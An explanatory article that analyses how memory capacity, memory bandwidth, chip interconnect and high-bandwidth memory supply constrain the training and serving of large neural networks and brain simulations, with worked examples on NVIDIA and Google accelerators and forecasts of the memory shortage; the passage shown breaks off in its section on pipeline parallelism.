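# How memory, interconnect and energy limit the size of neural networks, and what that means for AI timelines

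## What a computer must do to run a large neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples. The language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind, and some now have trillions of parameters. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts Kimi K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, at 2.8 trillion. Neuroscientists also simulate brain tissue with networks whose stored numbers describe synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In both cases, most of the computer's work is storing the network's numbers and moving them to the circuits that multiply and add.

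Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability (AI timelines) use computing power as an input. They usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and chipmakers advertise a peak rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A machine can run slower than this peak because its arithmetic circuits sit idle whenever data arrive late.

### Artificial networks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model is around ten thousand entries long. The model's parameters are arranged in layers, mostly as matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Each layer multiplies the vector by its matrices, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Engineers call these intermediate results activations. The layers have to run in order because each needs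 the output of the previous layer.

The Transformer, the dominant design for large language models, also has an attention step, in which the vector for one token draws on the vectors of other tokens. Matrix multiplication still accounts for most of the arithmetic, so *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) leaves nearly everything else out of its model of training.

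Multiplying a vector by a matrix uses every parameter in the matrix once, for one multiplication and one addition. This pair is a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and counts as two FLOP. A forward pass, one trip from input to output, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 trillion FLOP per token for a model with a trillion parameters. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which a layer holds several alternative sets of matrices (the experts) and the program sends each token through only some of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but the machine must still store every expert.

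Training adds a backward pass. The program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and works back through the layers to find the gradient. The gradient holds one number for each parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An update then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two of the same size in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the activations and one for the gradient of the parameters. Training therefore takes three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, or about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A trillion-parameter model without experts, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

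During training, developers run a batch of tokens, combine the gradients, and then update the parameters. A batch might contain 512 passages of 4,096 tokens each, or about two million tokens. Batching makes the hardware much more efficient because the chip can fetch a matrix once and use it for many tokens. When a finished model writes text, each new token depends on the previous one, so a single conversation normally supplies only one token at a time. Companies that serve models therefore batch the conversations of many users.

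### Spiking brain models

In a spiking model, each simulated neuron has a state, usually a voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and between signals it drifts back to its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a brief pulse that is the same every time. The spike reaches each of the neuron's targets through a synapse, which has a strength (how far the spike pushes the target's voltage) and a delay (how long the spike takes to arrive).

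A simulator advances in small steps of simulated time, commonly a tenth of a millisecond. In each step, it updates the neurons' voltages, identifies which neurons have fired, and sends those spikes to every processor that holds one of their targets. It then looks up the firing neurons' synapses and adds each synapse's strength to the target's input after that synapse's delay. It must either store each synapse's target, strength and delay or regenerate them when they are needed to process a spike.

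The simulation requires little arithmetic relative to the data it reads from memory. Suppose a model has a trillion synapses, each with an 8-byte record, and each neuron fires once per simulated second on average. The records fill 8 terabytes (TB; 1 TB is a trillion bytes). To keep pace with real time, the machine must read 8 TB of records every second, but it performs only a trillion additions with them, one for every 8 bytes, plus the updates of the neurons themselves. The records needed for a spike may also be scattered across memory, which makes them slower to fetch than one continuous block.

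### The levels of the machine

Any path that carries data has a bandwidth and a latency. Bandwidth is the number of bytes the path can carry per second. Latency is the delay before a message or operation completes, however little data it carries. The time a transfer takes is roughly the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, plus the latency, so latency accounts for most of the time for small messages and bandwidth for large ones.

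Large networks run on chips called accelerators. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes Google's accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), as basically a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. NVIDIA's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs), after their original use. The company's current model, Rubin, has 224 processor blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, which contain a total of 896 matrix-multiplying units, according to NVIDIA's engineering blog. Its peak speed for ordinary 16-bit numbers is 4 petaFLOP/s, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to NVIDIA's specification for the Vera Rubin rack.

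Data reach those units through several levels of storage, each larger and slower than the one inside it.

| Level | Capacity | Bandwidth per GPU | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory (Blackwell B200) | 126 MB shared cache, plus up to 228 KB of shared memory in each multiprocessor | 21 TB/s from the shared cache | 20 ns (nearest cache) to 150 ns (shared cache) |
| High-bandwidth memory (Rubin) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | hundreds of nanoseconds |
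| Links within a rack (Rubin) | 72 GPUs with 20.7 TB between them | 3 TB/s | a microsecond or more |
| Network between racks (Rubin) | as many racks as the site connects | 0.45 TB/s | several microseconds |

On-chip memory is static random-access memory (SRAM) built into the processor. It is fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The capacities in the table come from NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, a guide to the generation before Rubin. For Rubin, Ibarra and colleagues report 328 KB per multiprocessor, up from 228 KB, for a total of about 75 MB across 224 multiprocessors. Google's chips have more. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 128 MB for TPU 8t, the company's training chip, and 384 MB for TPU 8i, which it designed for serving models. Even TPU 8i has 750 times as much main memory as SRAM.

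That main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Each GPU is also connected to the others in its rack by links that NVIDIA sells as NVLink, and to other racks by the data-centre network. NVIDIA's bandwidth figures for these two connections count traffic in both directions, so a Rubin GPU can send data at half the quoted rates, about 1.5 TB/s within the rack and 0.225 TB/s to the rest of the site. Reading the full 288 GB from HBM would take 15 milliseconds, while sending it would take about a fifth of a second within the rack and 1.3 seconds to another rack. NVIDIA's blog gives somewhat higher peaks, up to 22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, but the orders of magnitude are the same.

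The latency figures are less certain because the Rubin specification omits them. The on-chip values come from *Nvidia’s B200*, which reports measurements by the hardware-testing site Chips and Cheese; the site also measured the 21 TB/s. The three lower entries in the latency column are rules of thumb and could be off by a factor of a few. Latency depends partly on distance and partly on the number of hops, which are the chips or switches a message passes through. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that for 1,024 TPUs in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid whose edges wrap around, the longest trip covers half of each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Google wired TPU 8i differently, which cut the longest trip to seven hops.

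### The rule of the slowest component

A chip can fetch the next block of data while it works on the present one. In the best case the arithmetic, the memory traffic and the network traffic overlap completely, and the job takes as long as the slowest of them:

time ≥ the largest of
- FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s
- bytes to and from memory ÷ memory bandwidth
- bytes to other chips ÷ link bandwidth

If nothing overlaps, the total is the sum of the times. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, recommends planning with the largest time, because good software usually comes close to it. When there are only two times, this estimate is off by at most a factor of two.

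Whether arithmetic or memory limits a job's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth gives the minimum intensity at which it can reach that peak. For Rubin with 16-bit numbers, this is 4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.92 × 10¹³, or about 208 FLOP per byte. The brain model, with its 8-byte records, performs an eighth of a FLOP per byte.

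A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 200 MB. That is more than the shared cache of a B200 holds, so we assume that Rubin also has to read the matrix from HBM, which takes 10.4 microseconds (µs). Multiplying the matrix by the vector for one token takes 2 × 10⁸ FLOP, which Rubin could finish in 0.05 µs. The arithmetic units are therefore busy for only about 0.5% of the time.

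With a batch of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes a thousand times as long, 50 µs. Memory traffic grows much less because the matrix is still transferred only once. Moving its 200 MB of parameters and the 40 MB of input and output vectors takes 12.5 µs, so arithmetic is now the bottleneck. The two times are equal at a batch of roughly 217 tokens. For a large matrix, the intensity is close to the number of tokens in the batch. How To Scale Your Model finds similar thresholds for older chips, about 240 tokens on Google's TPU v5e and 298 on NVIDIA's H100.

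Two GPUs can split the multiplication. Each takes half of every input vector and the matching half of the matrix, and computes a partial sum for every entry of the output. The GPUs must then exchange their partial sums over the network, 20 MB in each direction, and add them.

| Job | Arithmetic | Memory | Link | Least time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, one GPU | 0.05 µs | 10.4 µs | none | 10.4 µs |
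| 1,000 tokens, one GPU | 50 µs | 12.5 µs | none | 50 µs |
| 1,000 tokens, two GPUs in one rack | 25 µs | 6.8 µs | 13 µs | 25 µs |
| 1,000 tokens, two GPUs in different racks | 25 µs | 6.8 µs | 89 µs | 89 µs |

The second GPU halves the time if it is in the same rack, but if it is in a different rack the job takes longer than it would on one GPU. Only longer input vectors would help, because they add arithmetic without adding partial sums, while a larger batch increases both in proportion. With this way of splitting the work, the vectors would need more than about 5,300 entries to keep two GPUs in one rack busy, and more than about 35,500 for two in different racks. These times leave out latency, which adds little to a 50 µs job but would matter for the single token, whose 20 KB of partial sums would cross the rack in about a hundredth of a microsecond if latency were zero.

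Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured the effect in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), though on small, old models and an ordinary server processor. They compared BERT-Base, which processes all the tokens of a text together, with GPT-2, which generates one token after another. The two models are nearly the same size and need about the same number of FLOP for a text of a given length. GPT-2 took far longer at every length tested because it had to read its parameters again for each token. The gap shrinks when a model like GPT-2 reads a long prompt or serves a large batch, because the chip then multiplies matrices by matrices.

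The peak rate depends on the format of the numbers. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 17.5 for 8-bit, 35 for 4-bit training and 50 for 4-bit inference (running a finished model). The inference figure is "sparse", meaning it assumes that the chip can skip some values as zeros. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the bytes to move but more than quadruples Rubin's arithmetic rate, so the batch size at which arithmetic replaces memory as the limit rises from about 210 tokens to about 460.

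Even a job with high arithmetic intensity falls short of the chip's peak speed. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that H100 and B200 chips usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of the peak, and TPUs closer to 95 per cent. The shape of the network can cause a larger loss. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose attention step works on blocks 64 numbers wide, while the matrix units of recent TPUs need multiples of 256 to be fully used.

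## Memory: how much fits, how fast it can be read, and how much is made

### How much fits

A processor runs at full speed only on numbers in its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a model's size sets a minimum number of chips. Running a trained model takes enough memory for its parameters and some working space. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in 16-bit format, 1 byte in 8-bit and half a byte in 4-bit, so the parameters of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB, 1 TB or 0.5 TB.

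Training needs several more numbers for each parameter, including the gradient. Many developers use an update rule called Adam, which calculates each update from two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Engineers call these averages the optimizer state. A single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number, so the program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameter. A common arrangement uses 2 bytes for the working parameter, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy and 4 for each average, or 16 bytes in all.

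*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (Jha, 2026) cites a higher rule of thumb from the Ohio Supercomputer Center, 40 bytes per parameter, without breaking it down. The extra 24 bytes presumably cover activations and working space.

| A model of one trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Total | Rubin GPUs (288 GB) | H100 GPUs (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
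| Running it, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | 7 | 25 |
| Running it, 8-bit | 1 | 1 TB | 4 | 13 |
| Running it, 4-bit | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 2 | 7 |
| Training with Adam, without activations | 16 | 16 TB | 56 | 200 |
| Training, rule of thumb | 40 | 40 TB | 139 | 500 |

The rule of thumb could be far off for a large model because activations do not grow in proportion to parameters. In a model with 100 layers and vectors 10,000 entries long, keeping only the input to each layer until the backward pass takes 2 MB per token, or 4 TB for a batch of two million tokens. Each layer also produces a dozen or more other intermediate vectors of about the same length. To save memory, developers can process the batch in smaller portions and add up the gradients. They can also discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would add a third to the arithmetic, but Gholami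 and colleagues cite a version that recomputes only some activations and cuts activation memory up to fivefold for 20% more arithmetic.

Large training runs also store many copies of the model, because each group of chips uses its own copy to process a share of the batch. A hundred complete copies at 16 bytes per parameter would fill about 5,600 Rubin GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a way to save memory in which each group stores and updates only its share of the optimizer state, then sends the new parameters to the other groups. If that state includes the master copy of the parameters, the hundred groups need 412 TB in total, or about 1,400 GPUs.

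Even so, memory capacity rarely limits the size of the model a well-funded developer can train. The arithmetic alone for a ten-trillion-token training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP requires about 4,800 Rubin GPUs running for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Together, those GPUs have almost 90 times the 16 TB of memory in the table. Capacity matters more to people with few chips and to companies that serve finished models.

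People with few chips can move part of the data to the host computer's ordinary memory. Jha describes software called ZeRO-Offload that does this to train models of more than ten billion parameters on one GPU. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe modules that would put over 50 TB of such memory in a rack, compared with 20.7 TB of HBM in the Vera Rubin rack. But the GPU reaches ordinary memory over a slower path, so this memory suits data needed only once per update.

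### The ceiling on generation speed

To write one token, the machine has to read every parameter that the token uses. For a single user, this gives a simple limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Together, eight Rubin GPUs can hold the trillion-parameter model in 16-bit format and read 154 TB per second. The table shows their ceiling for several versions of the model, counting only the parameters.

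| Version of the model | Bytes read per token | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter used, 16-bit | 2 TB | 77 tokens per second |
| Every parameter used, 8-bit | 1 TB | 154 |
| Every parameter used, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 307 |
| One parameter in 20 used, 16-bit | 0.1 TB | 1,536 |
| One parameter in 20 used, 4-bit | 0.025 TB | 6,144 |

The last figure is also unachievable because of the time chips spend exchanging results. It allows 163 microseconds per token, but if the chips have to exchange results twice in each of 100 layers, and each exchange takes at least a microsecond, the exchanges alone take at least 200 microseconds.

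If a model uses all its parameters for every token and exactly fills the memory of its chips, its maximum speed doesn't depend on its size. Each chip reads its whole memory once per token, which takes 15 milliseconds on a Rubin and 24 on an H100. This limits the model to 67 tokens per second on Rubins and 42 on H100s. A company can raise the limit by spreading the model over more chips than it needs for storage. The 16-bit model could reach about 690 tokens per second across the 72 GPUs of a full rack, but most of each chip's memory would then be empty or used for other things.

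### Batches and the balance point

Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each parameter it reads. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how much reuse a chip needs by counting its memory traffic. To multiply an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix, the chip performs IJK multiply-accumulates (MAC), reads IK + KJ numbers and writes IJ. For square matrices of side n, it performs n³ MAC and reads or writes 3n² numbers, so with one byte per number it performs n/3 MAC per byte.

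NVIDIA's H100 (2022) can perform about 10¹⁵ MAC per second on 8-bit numbers and read 3.35 TB per second from memory, so its balance point is about 299 MAC per byte. Square 8-bit matrices must measure at least 896 on a side, three times the balance point, before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On Rubin, the balance point is about 456 MAC per byte and the minimum side is 1,367. The minimum is the same for 4-bit matrices on Rubin, because switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubles the arithmetic rate and halves the bytes per number.

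Training normally meets this threshold easily because a batch contains millions of tokens. It becomes harder when a developer splits the work over very many chips. Multiplying a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix by a batch of two million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ MAC. That work divides into about 278,000 cubes of side 896, enough to keep that many H100s busy at once, but only about 78,000 cubes of side 1,367, the size a Rubin needs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that a cube requires moving less data than any other block with the same amount of arithmetic. They also note that blocks this small can stay in on-chip memory between operations, so the chip can avoid the limit by skipping HBM altogether.

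Generation processes far fewer tokens at once, so a company needs a few hundred simultaneous users per copy of the model to reach the balance point. Models built from experts need many more. If each token uses one expert in 20, each expert processes only about a twentieth of the batch, and the balance point for 16-bit numbers on Rubin rises from about 208 tokens to about 4,200. The saving in bytes also shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens use different experts. If experts are assigned at random, 32 tokens use about 81% of them and 64 tokens use 96%.

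### The key-value cache

Attention adds a second kind of data, which batching does not help with. In each layer, the program computes two vectors from every token: a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant that token is to them, and a value, which holds what it passes on. These vectors stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. Its size per token of text is

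2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number

Attention works in parallel units called heads, each with its own portion of the vector. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers, each with 128 heads of 128 numbers. If every head had its own keys and values in 16-bit format, each token would take 8.3 MB of memory. In Meta's design, groups of 16 heads share one set, which cuts this to 516 KB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens still takes 51.6 GB, more than half the memory of an H100.

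Every user has a separate cache, and the machine must read all of it for each new token. With a batch of b users, the traffic is therefore

parameter bytes + b × cache bytes per user

The arithmetic also grows in proportion to the batch size b, so as the batch gets larger, the arithmetic intensity levels off at the arithmetic per user divided by the cache bytes per user. For Llama at 100,000 tokens of context, each new token takes about 0.81 trillion FLOP for the parameters and 0.83 trillion for attention, and the limit is about 32 FLOP per byte. Rubin needs 208 FLOP per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, so no batch size would bring it above about 15% of that peak.

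Memory capacity is also a limit, because a Vera Rubin rack that holds the model in 16-bit format has room for the caches of only about 385 such users. Reading the model and all the caches takes 15 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 2.2. Short conversations are much easier to serve. At 1,000 tokens of context, the arithmetic intensity can rise to almost 1,600 FLOP per byte, and a batch of about 240 users is enough to make arithmetic the bottleneck. The bottleneck on the same chip can therefore shift from arithmetic to memory bandwidth when it moves from brief questions to long documents or long chains of reasoning.

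### The memory wall, before and after 2022

Gholami and colleagues trace the term "memory wall" to William Wulf and Sally McKee, who argued in 1995 that processors were improving faster than main memory and that the gap would grow exponentially. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If a fetch takes more than five processor cycles, memory alone determines the program's speed, so a faster processor would not make it run faster.

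Over the 20 years that Gholami and colleagues examined, the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. That compounds to about 60,000-fold for arithmetic, 100-fold for memory and 30-fold for interconnect, so the arithmetic a chip could do per byte it read rose about 600-fold.

NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 and Rubin show a different pattern over the four years since.

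| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Growth per two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 16-bit | 0.99 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s | 2.0× |
| Peak rate, 8-bit | 1.98 petaFLOP/s | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 3.0× |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 1.9× |
| Links to nearby GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.8× |

Two chips from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and Rubin combines two large processor dies where the H100 has one, which inflates the growth in every row. Comparisons between rows are more reliable. Memory bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so the memory wall has eased at that precision, and the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has fallen from about 295 FLOP per byte to 208. Eight-bit arithmetic has kept up the old pace of 3.0-fold every two years, and its ratio to bandwidth has risen by about 50% in four years. The historical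 rates would have raised it by 250%. Part of the earlier gap between arithmetic and bandwidth growth also came from smaller number formats. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold gain in computing capability.

Models are also no longer outgrowing memory as fast as they did between 2018 and 2022. Gholami and colleagues found that in those years the largest Transformers grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Six years later, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is 16 times as many, or growth of about 2.5-fold every two years. The largest model in use may be bigger, because companies that keep their models closed seldom publish sizes.

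### Ways to store and read less

Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits reduces both the memory it needs and the data that must be moved. By 2024, according to Gholami and colleagues, developers could convert finished models to 4-bit numbers fairly easily and with little loss of accuracy, making them up to eight times smaller than at 32 bits. Going below 4 bits was much harder, as was training with fewer than 16. Hardware makers have since built for lower-precision training. NVIDIA quotes a 4-bit training rate for Rubin that is almost nine times the 16-bit rate.

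Low-precision formats save slightly less memory than their names suggest. NVIDIA's 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each parameter takes 4.5 bits. A trillion parameters then take 563 GB, which would leave only 13 GB on two Rubin GPUs for caches and everything else.

Developers can also delete parameters, which is called pruning. Gholami and colleagues report that up to 30% of neurons, or up to 80% of individual parameters, can be removed with little loss. The larger figure overstates the memory saved, because the machine must also record which parameters remain. If that record takes one bit per original parameter, removing 80% of the parameters shrinks a 16-bit model by a factor of 3.8 instead of 5, and a 4-bit model by a factor of only 2.2. Circuits that multiply whole blocks also handle the scattered gaps inefficiently.

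Mixture-of-experts models reduce memory reads as well as arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. When a machine serves one user, each token therefore requires about 5.5% of the reading that a model of the same size without experts would need. When a machine serves many users at once, most of the saving in reading disappears, but the saving in arithmetic remains.

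DeepSeek-V3 also has a much smaller cache. In each of its 61 layers it stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token, from which the program can recover the keys and values of all heads. This takes 70 KB per token, about a seventh of Llama's 516 KB. Some of the saving comes from having fewer layers, since Llama's design would take about 250 KB with 61 layers. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes 7 GB, compared with 51.6 GB for Llama. Storing the cache in 8-bit format would halve either figure.

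These savings multiply because each reduces a different factor in the same product. But developers have tended to use them for larger models and longer texts, and a cache made seven times smaller returns to its original size if the text becomes seven times longer.

### Why reinforcement learning runs into this limit

Training on existing text suits the hardware because all the tokens are available in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own training material. It makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model generates every attempt one token at a time, which is slow.

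Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a much larger share of the chip time because it runs at a lower percentage of peak speed. If training runs at 40% of peak and generation at 15%, as in the Llama example with long contexts, generation takes 47% of the time. If generation runs at 5% of peak, it takes 73%. The share rises further if developers discard some generated attempts without training on them.

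Long attempts cause an additional delay. At 67 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 25 minutes, and most of the others in the batch may have finished long before, leaving the chips with little parallel work. Developers can start new attempts in the meantime, but the model then trains on text from a slightly outdated version of itself. The same number of training FLOP now needs more memory bandwidth and more hours, which a forecast based only on FLOP would leave out.

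### How much high-bandwidth memory the industry can make

Increasing bandwidth per chip depends on HBM, and its makers have been unable to meet demand since late 2025. HBM is made of DRAM memory chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

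Micron told investors in December 2025 that making a gigabyte of HBM takes the factory capacity needed for three gigabytes of DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers, and that the ratio rises with each generation. By June 2026 the company put the ratio at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). At three to one, the 288 GB on one Rubin GPU displaces 864 GB of conventional memory, enough for 27 PCs with 32 GB each.

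Makers are converting capacity to HBM anyway. A Samsung executive told Reuters in September 2026 that HBM could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% a year earlier (Engadget, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*). Micron expects DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in each of the next two years (Tom's Hardware, *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*). If both figures count bits and the whole industry grows at that rate, HBM output would rise by roughly 80 to 90% in 2027.

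Rubin has 14 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for each gigabyte of HBM, up from 12 on the H100. Unless designers put less memory on each chip, the 16-bit computing power of each year's new accelerators can grow only slightly faster than the supply of HBM. Eight-bit computing power can grow faster, since its ratio to memory rose about 2.5-fold from the H100 to Rubin.

Estimates of the shortfall are rough. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. It also says makers would need to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap, against a projected 7.5%. These numbers cannot describe the same shortage, because two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12% would leave supply at 92% of the target, not 60%. The growth rates may refer to memory in general, or to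 factory capacity instead of bits produced. The 60% figure also depends on buyers' stated demand, and buyers who fear a shortage have reason to order more than they need.

Prices give firmer evidence. Engadget cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen 400%, or fivefold, between 2024 and the end of 2026. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce as saying that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose another 10 to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Micron's gross margin was 57% in the quarter it reported in December 2025. 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* reports that it had reached 87% by the quarter that ended in early September 2026. This means Micron's selling prices rose from about 2.3 times production cost to about 7.7 times.

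The high price of conventional DRAM also gives manufacturers less reason to make HBM. A wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of conventional DRAM, so HBM must sell for about three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. Micron has contracted most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices, which its chief executive said narrowed the margin gap between HBM and conventional DRAM. AI companies are therefore bidding against makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers for the same wafers.

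AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October 2026 that her company needed more advanced wafers and that memory was tight across the industry. An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared, very densely wired base. *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investor newsletter Money Morning, says packaging capacity is growing but remains a bottleneck. The memory stacks are packaged on separate lines, and Micron expects its new Singapore plant for this work to contribute meaningfully in 2027.

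New factories take years to build, and CSIS puts the cost of one at $15–20 billion. In December 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its first new Idaho plant in mid-2027, the second plant to be running by the end of 2028, and supply from New York in 2030 or later. SK Hynix's planned plants are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

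Memory makers have pushed back the date when they expect the shortage to ease. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, it warned that the wider memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Micron said in September 2026 that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026).

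These companies all profit when customers expect scarcity, but the customers are backing the forecasts with money. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Micron's buyers have committed to over 75% of its 2027 output, some under contracts that require them to pay even if they don't take delivery.

Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, is more optimistic. It forecasts that the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027 as new DRAM capacity opens, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). That forecast covers the whole memory market, so HBM could stay scarce for longer. Demand could also fall before the factories are ready. In late October, Ganglani notes, SK Hynix's shares were down by about half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried that delays in data-centre construction and doubts about returns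 would slow AI spending. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk that today's investment will end in overcapacity.

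## Moving data between chips during training

Developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, and the number has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original Transformer took 12 hours to train on 8 GPUs in 2017, while Llama 3.1 405B took two months on about 16,000 GPUs.

Adding chips helps only while they spend most of their time on arithmetic. If a developer doubles the number of chips but keeps the same model and batch, each chip does half as much arithmetic. The data each chip must exchange falls by less than half, and hardly at all with some ways of splitting the work. Past some cluster size, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

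### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a share of the batch. Before every update, the copies must add up their gradients so that they all change in the same way. In this operation, called an all-reduce, each GPU starts with a partial sum and ends with the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each GPU must receive almost two numbers for every number in the result, although switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve this.

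Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, as in the earlier example of two GPUs sharing one multiplication. The GPUs must combine their partial results with an all-reduce in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes each token's vector to the GPU with the next layers. In mixture-of-experts models, expert parallelism puts the experts on different GPUs and sends each token's vector to the GPU that holds its expert.

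The table gives the traffic per update, summed over all GPUs, when a developer uses a single method to split a model n ways. N is the number of parameters, b the batch size in tokens and L the number of blocks, each of which contains two large matrices. The vectors between blocks have d_model entries, and the longer vectors inside a block have d_ff. The last column is a worked example with 100 blocks, vectors of 25,000 and 100,000 entries, a batch of 4 million tokens and a 100-way split.

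| Method | What it divides | Numbers exchanged per update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the batch | 2N(n − 1) | 99 trillion |
| Tensor | each matrix | about 8bL√(d_model × d_ff × n) | 1,600 trillion |
| Pipeline | the sequence of layers | 2b × d_model × (n − 1) | 20 trillion |
| Expert | the set of experts | 2b × d_model × (L − 1)(n − 1)/n | 20 trillion |

The example model has 500 billion parameters, except in the last row, where it has 100 experts per block and each token uses one of them. Sending each token to several experts creates more traffic, because the GPUs must also combine the experts' results.

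Tensor parallelism requires by far the most communication of these methods, so developers normally keep it within a group of GPUs that share fast links. However, its communication grows only with the square root of n, which makes it more attractive in very large clusters. Data parallelism moves the same amount of data whatever the batch size, so a larger batch allows more arithmetic per byte moved. Pipeline and expert parallelism can share some of their traffic, since one transfer can take a vector to both the next layer and the right expert.

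Large runs combine the methods because the number of GPUs is the product of the splits, while the traffic is closer to their sum. The developers of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism across 4,096 GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, if network traffic were the only concern, a cluster 16 times larger should have twice as many data splits, twice as many pipeline splits and four times as many tensor splits.

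### Idle time in a pipeline

The last GPU in a pipeline can't start until the first tokens have passed through all the others. To shorten the wait, developers cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the share of time each GPU spends idle is

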